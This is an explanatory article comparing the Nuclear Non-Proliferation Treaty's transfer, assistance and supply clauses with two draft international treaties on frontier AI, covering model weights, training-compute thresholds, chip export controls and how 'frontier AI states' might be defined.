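# Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty clauses on transfer, assistance and supply in draft treaties on frontier AI

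## What Articles I to III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty say, and what they would govern in AI

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, and the parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. States with nuclear weapons promised not to pass them on, states without them promised not to get them, and all parties kept the right to civil nuclear energy. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, counts 191 states parties, including North Korea, whose withdrawal in 2003 remains legally contested. That number could fall, because members of Iran's parliament were debating in November 2026 whether to leave, as Euronews reported in *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

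Several proposals for a treaty on frontier AI, meaning the most capable current AI systems, take the NPT as a model. The first three of its eleven articles matter most for controlling who gets what. The text published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, divides the parties into two classes. A nuclear-weapon state is one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. There are five: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other state is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Articles I to III contain five main duties, which the parties legally owe to one another. Each duty governs dealings with a particular counterpart.

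| Clause | Who owes the duty | Counterpart | Act that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article I, first half (non-transfer) | Each nuclear-weapon state | Any recipient | Handing over a nuclear explosive device, or control over one |
| Article I, second half (non-assistance) | Each nuclear-weapon state | Any non-nuclear-weapon state | Helping, encouraging or inducing it to make or acquire a device |
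| Article II | Each non-nuclear-weapon state | Any giver or helper | Receiving, making or acquiring a device; seeking or receiving help to make one |
| Article III, paragraph 1 | Each non-nuclear-weapon state | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Refusing inspection, or keeping nuclear material outside it |
| Article III, paragraph 2 (safeguarded supply) | Every party | Any non-nuclear-weapon state | Supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment without inspection of the material |

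### Article I: transfer and assistance

Article I is a single sentence that binds only the five nuclear-weapon states. When the IAEA Bulletin printed the *Text of the NPT* (1985), it added a label beside the article identifying it as the undertaking by those states.

The first half of Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices "to any recipient whatsoever". This covers allies, companies, armed groups and other nuclear-weapon states, without exception. The United States would break the clause by giving Britain a finished warhead, even though Britain has its own. The ban also covers transferring "control over" a weapon, which means giving somebody else the power to use it even if the weapon itself stays where it is. The treaty does not define control, and this later mattered for American bombs on allied soil in Europe. The words "directly,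 or indirectly" extend the ban to transfers through a middleman.

Despite that breadth, the only forbidden objects are explosive devices. A state that ships plutonium, a warhead component or a blueprint has not transferred a nuclear weapon.

The second half of the article deals with such help. Each nuclear-weapon state undertakes "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or otherwise acquire a device. "In any way" covers money, designs, training and parts. "Encourage" and "induce" also cover conduct in which nothing is transferred, such as urging a neighbour to build a bomb. But the second half covers fewer recipients than the first, because it applies only to help for non-nuclear-weapon states. Read literally, Article I allows one nuclear-weapon state to help another design a warhead, but not to hand the warhead over.

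The article contains no test of knowledge, intent or degree, so it does not settle whether a university assists a weapons programme by teaching reactor physics to a student who later joins one. Article IV, by contrast, favours sharing, since it commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful uses. The same physics serves both weapons and peaceful uses, so the line between assistance and exchange depends on how governments read the two articles together.

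### Article II and the duty to accept inspection

Article II puts the matching duties on non-nuclear-weapon states. They may not receive a device, or control over one, "from any transferor whatsoever". They may not make one or acquire one by other means, and they may not "seek or receive any assistance" in making one. Because of the word "seek", a government breaks the article by asking for such help, even if every supplier refuses.

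Articles I to III do not expressly forbid one non-nuclear-weapon state to help another get a nuclear weapon. Article I binds only nuclear-weapon states, Article II covers only what a non-nuclear-weapon state itself makes, seeks or receives, and the supply rule in Article III covers only certain goods. An AI treaty that copied the two classes of state word for word would leave the same gap, so countries with strong AI industries just outside the top class would be free to help others catch up.

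Article III, paragraph 1, requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards (inspection, accounting and monitoring) under an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The safeguards serve "the exclusive purpose of verification" that the state is keeping its own promises. They apply to all "source or special fissionable material" in its peaceful nuclear activities. Source material is chiefly natural uranium and thorium, and special fissionable material includes plutonium and enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore track this material through declared plants and compare what went in with what came out.

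The treaty leaves the practical details to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites this as a precedent for leaving technical numbers out of an AI treaty. A state can be party to the treaty for years without an inspection agreement. Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia still have none, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

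Article III, paragraph 1 places no duty on the five nuclear-weapon states, so the treaty sets up no inspections to check that they comply with Article I. If one of them gave a weapon away, IAEA inspectors might detect it, but only in the receiving state.

### Article III, paragraph 2: supply on a condition

Unlike the earlier rules, the supply rule binds "each State Party", nuclear-armed or not, and allows supply on a condition instead of prohibiting it outright. A party undertakes not to provide certain goods to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes "unless" the nuclear material involved is under safeguards.

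Paragraph 2 covers two kinds of goods. The first is nuclear material, and the second is equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material. A gas centrifuge for enriching uranium fits the second description, but an ordinary pump that any chemical works might buy does not. The treaty does not list the items that qualify, so supplier governments later had to write a list. The paragraph applies only to physical goods, not to know-how.

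Suppose a company in one party's territory wants to sell centrifuges to a non-nuclear-weapon state. Its government may allow the sale only if the uranium the centrifuges will process is subject to IAEA safeguards. Because the condition applies to the material, inspectors are mainly concerned with what the centrifuges process. The rule also covers buyers outside the treaty, because the text refers to any non-nuclear-weapon state, but it does not cover sales to the five nuclear-weapon states.

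Paragraph 3 adds that safeguards must avoid hampering economic development and international co-operation. Read with Article IV, this means that states are normally expected to allow supply. Some AI proposals use the nuclear precedent very differently, with the aim of keeping advanced chips away from outsiders.

### The things an AI treaty would control

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the nearest thing in AI to a finished nuclear device. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes how an automated training process sets hundreds of billions to trillions of these numbers. Anyone with the file of weights and enough chips can run the model.

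Developers let others use their models in two main ways. With a hosted model, the developer or a cloud company keeps the weights on its own machines, and users send requests and get answers over a network. The provider can watch for misuse, refuse a customer or switch the service off. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, run them in private and train them further, and the provider has no control after the download. Many of the limits on what a model will do are in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can remove those limits. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could strip the safeguards out of stolen weights and redistribute the unconstrained version at scale.

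Producing the weights takes training compute, the total number of calculations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a proposal for a worldwide means of pausing large training runs, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) favour the FLOP count as a trigger because regulators can fix it in advance. The European Union's AI Act already uses this measure, and presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk. But better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer calculations, so a fixed threshold lets through more capable models each year.

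Compute comes from physical chips, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual case for controlling them: large training runs need facilities that draw a lot of power, sellers can withhold advanced chips from particular buyers, and the calculations can be counted. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. In 2023, three companies made cutting-edge logic chips: TSMC, which was dominant, Samsung and Intel. Their factories depend on specialised equipment, such as the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines made by the Dutch firm ASML. The chip trade is the part of AI that looks most like the nuclear trade, but the likeness is imperfect. Ansari points out that chips are not radioactive and that border guards have no simple instrument for detecting them.

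The US began with this hardware, tightening controls on exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China from October 2022. A January 2025 rule extended the controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes this sequence as a move from chips to weights.

Research know-how is the hardest of these objects to control. It includes training methods, data recipes and the judgement of experienced staff. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) observes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and therefore hard to secure. Small experiments can also produce them. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needed less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher judges a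 cluster of that size to be effectively undetectable. Testing whether an idea still works at full scale takes far more hardware, so inspectors are more likely to notice.

AI systems now do part of this research, and Scher expects their share to grow to most or all of it. Handing over such a system's weights would then count as both transfer and assistance under a treaty modelled on Article I, because the recipient would get a finished system that could also do this research.

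Model weights can be copied, which complicates all of these comparisons. A state that gives away a warhead no longer has it, and the recipient must hide, guard and maintain it, whereas a state that shares a weights file keeps its own copy. Another copy costs almost nothing, the recipient can make a thousand more, and no one can recall the file once it is public. IAEA-style accounting is designed to detect missing material, so it would not detect copying. Frontier weights can run to terabytes, and Ansari cites research suggesting that this may make illicit copying somewhat easier to spot than with smaller files. Nuclear weapon designs can also be copied, but turning a design into a bomb still requires plutonium or enriched uranium and a factory. Weights are already the product of the expensive work, and running them requires chips, which are on general sale for other uses.

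### Who borrows from the nuclear regime, and what they take

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy or institutions. The nuclear model appeals most to people concerned with global catastrophe and international security. In 2023, three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an oversight body like the IAEA. The EU's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles are based instead on product-safety law and ideas of responsible innovation.

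Authors draw most often on the IAEA, usually with reservations about its weak enforcement and about how much harder software is to monitor than uranium. A second group would control chips as the nuclear regime controls fissile material. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", combines domestic regulation and the sharing of AI's benefits with limits on what non-participating states can buy. The NPT itself appears less often. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", which would allow a limited spread of advanced AI and add norms of use and benefit-sharing. Outside Hatz's account, Ansari describes Belfield's plan for a "Secure Chips Agreement", an NPT for state-of-the-art AI chips.

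Critics of the analogy say that the two technologies differ too much. AI is a general-purpose technology, mostly in private hands, and governments do not agree on its dangers as they did on the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that the comparison can still provide concepts and lessons from past failures, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, none of which requires the two cases to be alike. This is a fair reply for a historian or a strategist, but it is less helpful to someone drafting a treaty. Hatz accepts that applying a nuclear policy directly to AI would require a much closer resemblance, and borrowing a treaty clause means doing just that. Hatz also reports the view that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

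Most of the borrowing in the review concerns institutions and strategies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, borrowed from the treaty text itself. In its *Summary* (2026) of a draft agreement, MIRI names Article I of the NPT as the model for the draft's first article.

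## Two draft treaties that turn the nuclear clauses into bans on everyone

Two published drafts contain enough treaty language to compare with the NPT clause by clause. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) offers the shorter one, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, as a template for world leaders. The longer one is the MIRI draft of November 2025. Both borrow from the NPT but drop its distinction between states that may keep nuclear weapons and states that may not. They forbid everyone from building the most powerful AI, which changes how much they need a rule against transfer.

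### Miotti's list of forbidden acts

Miotti, of the AI company Conjecture, says the treaty draws on the NPT, the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention and a 2023 blueprint for a treaty on AI safety. The treaty most clearly resembles the NPT in its preamble, its review conferences, and its promises to share the benefits of safe AI and to negotiate an end to the arms race. The preamble replaces the NPT's reference to the devastation that nuclear war would bring upon all mankind with one to the catastrophic consequences of an AI disaster for all humankind.

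The central ban is in Article II, paragraph 1, under which each party "undertakes to prohibit the civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold, which starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. Systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP stay legal if their developers follow rules on matters such as information security and outside audits. Every party has the same duties, whether or not it has an AI industry.

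Such a list of acts is closer to chemical weapons law than to the NPT. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids all its parties to keep chemical weapons and, separately, to "transfer, directly or indirectly, chemical weapons to anyone". A party that makes a chemical weapon, stores it and then gives it away breaks the convention at each step.

Miotti defines nine terms but not "transfer", and the word appears nowhere else in the articles. The NPT does not define transfer either, but a warhead is a single object, and people can usually tell who has it. Transferring model weights could plausibly mean several things. A company might send a copy of the file to a foreign partner, publish it for download, or rent out access while keeping the file. A foreign buyer might also acquire the whole company, so that the weights have a new owner but stay on the same server.

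The treaty's only hint about what counts as a transfer concerns rented access. Article IV requires emergency plans for stopping the "proliferation" of a dangerous model, and its example is withdrawing access through an application programming interface (API), the connection by which customers' software reaches a hosted model. Miotti therefore seems to regard hosted access as one way for a model to spread. This does not settle whether hosted access is a transfer, but the answer makes little difference under Article II, because deployment and use are illegal too. It would matter if the parties later allowed use under licence but kept the ban on transfer.

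Article II also differs from the NPT in that parties to Miotti's draft undertake to prohibit transfer, while a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT undertakes not to transfer a weapon. The obvious way to comply with Article II is a national law with penalties, which suits a technology that is mostly privately owned. The word "military" extends the prohibition to a government's own programmes.

Paragraph 4 adds a ban on human-level AI and superintelligence at any level of compute, but it covers only "development and use". Someone with a human-level system trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP could give it away without breaking either paragraph. Paragraph 5 likewise requires parties to report to the UN Security Council people suspected of developing or using highly dangerous systems, but not people suspected of passing them on. The gap would widen over time because, according to Article III, dangerous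 systems can be expected to need less and less compute.

Miotti's treaty has no counterpart to the second half of NPT Article I or to the rule on safeguarded supply. A party could sell chips to a state outside the treaty, or let its engineers go there to train a model above the threshold, as long as its own law did not cover conduct abroad. Parties must declare "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, though the treaty gives no figure for "large", and must later negotiate over inspections and an international agency. Hardware declarations can help expose a forbidden training run but not the copying of a file, so detecting a transfer would depend on informants and intelligence services.

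### The structure and thresholds of the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta at MIRI, is a draft treaty whose fifteen articles would set up a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI). It defines ASI as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the amount of computation instead.

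Parties may train models freely up to 10²² FLOP. Above that level, they must report each training run beforehand and obtain approval, and inspectors check that the run uses only techniques from an approved list. The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It also bans post-training (further training of a finished model) above 10²³ FLOP, and counts any training of a model made before the agreement as post-training.

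Developers had already passed the top limit when MIRI proposed it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. MIRI cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below existing practice. The comparison does not hold for existing models, because the parties to MIRI's treaty would not scrap any.

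The training limits depend on control of hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a declared and monitored facility. At 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, 16 such chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but need two years to reach 10²⁴, so a hidden cluster of permitted size is poorly suited to training a frontier model. Other articles provide for tracking chip production and short-notice inspections, restrict research, and protect whistleblowers. As a last resort, parties may use force against anyone who is building superintelligence.

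An earlier version appeared on the companion website for the September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It sets the same numerical limits, and its Article I is almost identical except that it uses the traditional treaty word "shall". The two versions differ mainly in who decides. The earlier text creates an International Superintelligence Agency answerable to a conference of all parties, while the November text gives authority to a council that starts with only the United States and China. Under the earlier text, a developer could treat a medium-sized training run as approved if the agency did not reply or ask for more time within thirty days. The November text requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

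The later draft also requires its technical body to share information about declared training runs with the United States and China, whereas the agency in the earlier draft would keep it to itself unless it found a violation. Amendments now take effect once the council agrees, rather than needing every party's acceptance. The limits on research first covered any improvement in the methods behind frontier models, but now cover only work that would make material progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification.

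### MIRI's Article I beside the nuclear original

Article I of the NPT limits what the five nuclear-weapon states may do for others, while Article I of MIRI's draft treaty binds every party and covers what each does domestically. A party must not "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence, must prevent such work within its jurisdiction, and must not allow activities that materially advance towards it.

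The commentary in the MIRI draft prints the NPT article in full and calls the new one stronger. It credits the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear states, but notes that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired the bomb outside the treaty and that North Korea did so after leaving it. The world has survived those failures, but the commentary argues that it would not survive one with superintelligence, so a promise not to help others build it is not enough. The draft therefore adds a duty to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures that other parties take against development in states outside the agreement.

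The new article is stronger than the nuclear clauses in that it binds every party and bans superintelligence itself. The added duty is weaker than it looks, because the word "or" allows a party to comply by standing aside. MIRI confirms in its summary that signatories don't have to enforce the ban on outsiders. Article I also omits the nuclear treaty's promises not to transfer, assist, encourage or induce. It mentions activities that advance towards superintelligence, but only "as described in this Agreement", so whether a party may hand over a model depends on the later articles.

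MIRI's other precedent for Article I, the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, also has a transfer clause. It prohibits the use of such lasers and their transfer "to any State or non-State entity". The commentary quotes the protocol as an example of stopping a dangerous technology early, and MIRI adopted that idea but not the transfer clause.

The drafts could more easily drop the Non-Proliferation Treaty's distinction between states with and without nuclear weapons because nobody yet has a superintelligence to keep. The MIRI draft creates a different inequality, since parties may own and make AI chips under supervision, while Article I denies both to non-parties.

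The table sets the main duties in NPT Articles I to III beside the nearest provisions in the two drafts.

| NPT clause | Miotti, 2023 | MIRI draft, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Article I, first half: no transfer of weapons | Article II.1: every party prohibits transfer of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP; no definition of transfer | No equivalent for models; Article VI restricts sales of chips and chip-making equipment |
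| Article I, second half: no help in getting weapons | No equivalent | Article VIII.4: no help with prohibited research |
| Article II: no making or acquiring weapons | Article II.1 and II.4: every party prohibits development; II.1 also covers possession | Articles I and IV: no party builds superintelligence or trains above the limits; no ban on possessing existing models |
| Article III, paragraph 1: acceptance of inspection | Article V: declaration of hardware, with inspections left to later negotiation | Articles IV, V, VII and X: inspection in every party, including the leading powers |
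| Article III, paragraph 2: supply only under safeguards | No equivalent | Article VI: authorised and tracked chip sales, with a presumption of denial for outsiders |

### What the MIRI draft does about existing weights

None of the fifteen articles in the MIRI draft forbids a party to transfer the weights of an existing model. Article IV regulates training. Its notes estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of the weights were public or soon would be, and the draft concludes that no treaty could feasibly stop people from using them. It does consider it feasible to prevent large modifications, so it sets a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training.

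That is a good argument for leaving out weights that anyone can already download, but not for leaving out closed models, whose weights a single company may still control. Under the draft, such a company could publish the weights of a model above the limit the day after the agreement entered into force, or sell a copy to a buyer in a non-party state.

The closest thing to a rule on access is in Article XIII, which lets the coalition's technical body test models made under the agreement. Parties "will not gain access to AI models they did not train" unless the owner agrees. In context, this protects owners from losing a model through an inspection. Read as a general rule on transfer, it would leave the decision to the owner, whereas NPT Article I bars transfers even when the owner is willing.

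Another provision requires a party to hand over weights. During a monitored training run, the party must give the technical body checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) on request, and also the final model. Article X obliges the technical body to pass all the information it receives to the United States and China, unfiltered. Taken literally, that could include the checkpoints, although Article XIII denies parties access to models they did not train. The specific rule about models would probably prevail over the general one about information, but the draft does not resolve the conflict. The earlier version largely avoided it because its agency kept the details of lawful training runs to itself.

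Non-parties can also keep using hosted models, because the current text does not ban API access for them. The notes to Article VI mention such a ban as a further step the coalition could take if necessary. A state that withdraws must give up its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, but the withdrawal article does not require it to delete any weights.

For the period before the agreement, the appendices on preparation and staging recommend that Washington and Beijing work out standards for open-weight models that might help in making biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and that AI projects improve their security against terrorists and rogue states. They also propose that the two governments confidentially brief each other every year on their most consequential AI systems, expressly excluding weights and algorithms. None of these measures would prohibit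 a party from sharing an existing model.

### When a ban on making still needs a rule on giving

A ban on transferring something matters most when someone may lawfully possess it. The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons, so it needs Article I to stop them from sharing those weapons. Under the MIRI draft, nobody may lawfully possess a superintelligence. A state could give one away only after building it or accepting it from someone who had, and the agreement exists to prevent anyone from building one. Miotti's treaty works the same way for every system above 10²⁴ FLOP, because possession is already a breach.

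Even so, universal bans usually keep clauses on transfer and assistance. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its parties to transfer the weapons or to assist anyone in prohibited activities. Such clauses still matter if someone makes a weapon despite the ban, or if a party wants to help a state that never accepted the ban.

With AI, the more pressing case is models that predate the treaty, and the two drafts treat these very differently. Miotti's draft makes no exception for them. On the day the treaty took effect, each party would have to outlaw running any existing model above 10²⁴ FLOP, and also possessing a downloaded copy. The ban on transfer would then apply to thousands of private holders, few of whom any government could find. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by letting people keep and run old models, but this creates a large class of lawful holders, which is the situation NPT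 Article I addresses.

MIRI's controls on hardware cannot fully replace a transfer rule, because running a finished model takes far less equipment than training one. The largest unmonitored cluster may have 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its chips, more than enough for a model with 600 billion weights stored at one byte each, which takes up 600 gigabytes. The model's new owner could also retrain it on the same machines for about a week before reaching 10²² FLOP, the point at which they would have to report the training. A recipient inside the coalition could therefore run and adapt a very large model, and no one would have a right to inspect the work.

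The paper accepts this because it judged existing models fairly harmless. As of August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence merely by running. The paper also acknowledges that a model able to cause a catastrophe in use, or to automate much of AI development, would call for controls on running models as well as on training them. Its judgment about existing models is harder to defend now that AI systems do part of AI research themselves. If governments signed the same text today, it would leave much more capable models free to circulate than those the paper considered.

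Changes to the thresholds would create more lawful holders over time. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, regulators would have to cut a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years to hold capability steady. If a laboratory had lawfully trained a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP in the meantime, keeping it would become illegal under Miotti's treaty when the parties lowered the threshold. Under MIRI's, the laboratory could still keep the model and give it to anyone, because Article IV limits only training. The MIRI draft restricts research partly to slow the fall in the computation needed. Miotti's treaty has no such restriction, and its threshold would need frequent cuts.

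MIRI's exemptions raise the same difficulty. The technical body may authorise training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, but Article IV sets no conditions on who may later receive the weights.

The word "transfer" in Miotti's treaty still matters for states outside it. That treaty would enter into force sixty days after a second state ratified it, so nearly every other state might be outside at the start. A company in either founding state could not lawfully send a model above the threshold to any of them. The MIRI draft relies instead on denying outside states chips and, in an emergency, on sanctions or force. But its article on force requires credible evidence of activities aimed at building or deploying superintelligence, and giving a state an older model would not count unless it was part of such a project. Whether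 the gift broke the ban on assisting prohibited research would similarly depend on what the recipient meant to do.

A modest clause could close much of this gap by forbidding parties to give non-parties the weights of any unreleased model trained with more than a stated number of FLOP, including models trained before the agreement. It could not recall weights that are already public, and secret copies would remain hard to detect. But a deliberate transfer by a government or a large company would be a breach regardless of what the recipient did with the weights.

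### Where the drafts stand politically

Both texts remain proposals by private authors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, and its abstract acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. MIRI's May 2026 summary mentions widespread calls for a prohibition but names no government that has adopted the draft or proposed a text with similar clauses. The public support the authors cite comes mainly from a late 2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people called for a halt to superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public backing.

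MIRI expects states to adopt the draft in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. The declaration would build on their 2024 agreement to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons systems, which concerns how states use AI, not who may receive it. Notification of large training runs would follow, along with the disclosures that omit weights. Binding limits on training would come only after the two sides had tested ways to verify them.

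Companies could keep training and releasing models during those earlier stages. Each year of delay would add to the number of powerful models that people lawfully hold when the agreement takes effect, and the draft has no rule on transferring them. The staged plan is more realistic than immediate adoption, but it makes the missing transfer clause more important.

A more literal copy of NPT Articles I to III would start from that stock of existing models and accept that some states will keep theirs. The "NPT+" of Emery-Xu and colleagues and Belfield's agreement on chips come closer to this, since they try to manage the spread of advanced AI instead of ending its development. Such a treaty cannot bind all states alike, so its drafters would first have to decide which ones may keep frontier AI.

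## Which countries would count as frontier AI states

Article IX, paragraph 3 of the NPT, in the text published by UNODA, defines the states that could keep nuclear weapons as those that had set off a nuclear explosion before 1967. An AI treaty with two classes of states would need a similar definition, and the obvious candidates produce different lists of countries.

### A public event and a closed date

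Article IX relies on a nuclear explosion, which is hard to hide. The United States (1945), the Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952), France (1960) and China (1964) had all exploded a device by the deadline. Other governments could detect such tests from tremors and radioactive fallout, so nobody had to trust a declaration or judge whose arsenal was big enough. The deadline had passed eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no country could qualify by hurrying to test.

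This definition depends only on a state's history, so a nuclear-weapon state that dismantled its last warhead would keep the status. France and China had the status from the start, although they did not join the treaty until 1992. South Africa secretly built six bombs but never had a confirmed test. It dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, after the treaty's cutoff of 1 January 1967 for nuclear-weapon states. It can therefore join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its weapons, and it has stayed outside. Changing the cutoff would require an amendment under Article VIII, approved by a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors at the time. Any one of the five can therefore block the change. In 2008,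 supplier governments that wanted to sell India civil nuclear goods exempted it from their export guidelines without changing its legal status.

The NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state also applies to countries outside the treaty, so India is legally a non-nuclear-weapon state. Article I forbids the five recognized nuclear-weapon states from helping it make more weapons, even though it has had them for decades. An AI treaty with a fixed cutoff date would put any country that reached the frontier after that date in the same position.

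The size of the class matters too, because Article I restrains only members of the class, and its ban on assistance does not cover help they give each other. The United States and Britain have exchanged information on warhead design since a 1958 agreement, and Article I leaves them free to do so. Under the same wording, two frontier AI states could help each other in any way short of handing over a finished model. This would matter little in a class of two rivals who guard their secrets, but in a class of six or seven it would let the weakest members catch up with American or Chinese help.

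A small class creates the opposite problem. If only the United States and China were frontier AI states, a French or British laboratory could train a third country's engineers without its own government breaching the treaty. Drafters could avoid both problems by making every party promise not to assist anyone, and using the two classes only to decide what each party may keep.

### Six tests and seven places

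AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test explosion. A training run looks much like other data-centre work from outside the building, and the developer decides whether to announce the result. Drafters would therefore need a less obvious marker. They could name the countries, set a cutoff date as the NPT does, or measure training compute, model capability, the chips a country hosts or the chips it makes.

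The table applies one version of each test to seven places, with Brazil standing for the many countries that have no leading AI developer. The cut-offs are illustrative:

- **Named list:** the two founding members of the council in the MIRI draft.
- **Closed date:** a local developer trained a model above 10²⁴ FLOP before 1 January 2025.
- **Training compute:** a large share of the computation behind frontier models in 2026.
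- **Capability:** a local developer within a year of the best model.
- **Chips hosted:** a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity.
- **Chips made:** volume production of leading AI chips.

| Place | Named list | Closed date | Training compute | Capability | Chips hosted | Chips made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Designs most, makes few |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Borderline | Small share |
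| France | No | Probably | No | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | Depends on Google DeepMind | No | Depends on Google DeepMind | No | No |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Yes | No | No | Not yet | No |
| Taiwan | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Brazil | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Naming only the United States and China as frontier AI states has good support. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but these two control most of the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026). However, a list of names sets no standard for inclusion, so a country left off would have only its bargaining power to rely on.

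Under the closed date, the United Arab Emirates would unexpectedly qualify. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion weights trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. France probably qualifies through the company Mistral, whose Mistral Large 2 of July 2024 has 123 billion weights. Training a model of that size passes 10²⁴ FLOP after about 1.4 trillion tokens, a modest amount for the time, though Mistral has not published how many it used.

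Raising the limit to 10²⁵ FLOP would exclude the Emirati model Falcon, but it would also exclude China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3 came closer than Falcon to the best models of its day, despite using slightly less compute. Training compute alone is therefore a poor way to tell a leading country from one that has paid for a single large run.

Adding up computation across all of a country's models gives a clearer result. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* divides the estimated training compute of frontier models by country, using a database from the research group Epoch AI. In the August 2026 update, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. When a model is associated with several countries, the dashboard splits its compute equally among them. A treaty would also need a rule for assigning laboratories such as Google DeepMind, which has its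 headquarters in London and an American owner. Britain would have a leading laboratory if the treaty went by location, but probably not if it went by ownership.

Capability is closest to what the treaty's drafters would care about, but outsiders can test only the models that developers let them use. A government with a secret model would have no score, much as South Africa had nuclear weapons but no test explosion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimated in 2025 that, judging by published models, the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the United States and the next country a couple of years behind. Counting models gives the same top two but puts South Korea, which rarely appears on lists of AI powers, third. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reproduces Epoch AI's count of notable language models from 2025, with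 104 for the United States, 62 for China, nine for South Korea, six for Europe and two for Britain.

Chips are easier to observe. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022. Epoch could estimate this from customs records because plants in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips. Governments could use the same method without entering data centres, although it would miss smuggled chips.

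Whether China meets this test depends on the unit of measurement. It has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the performance, partly because export controls have left it with weaker chips. By electrical power, its share is around 11%, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. A threshold of 15% would make China a frontier state by number of chips but not by performance. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China had three of the sixty or so largest AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026.

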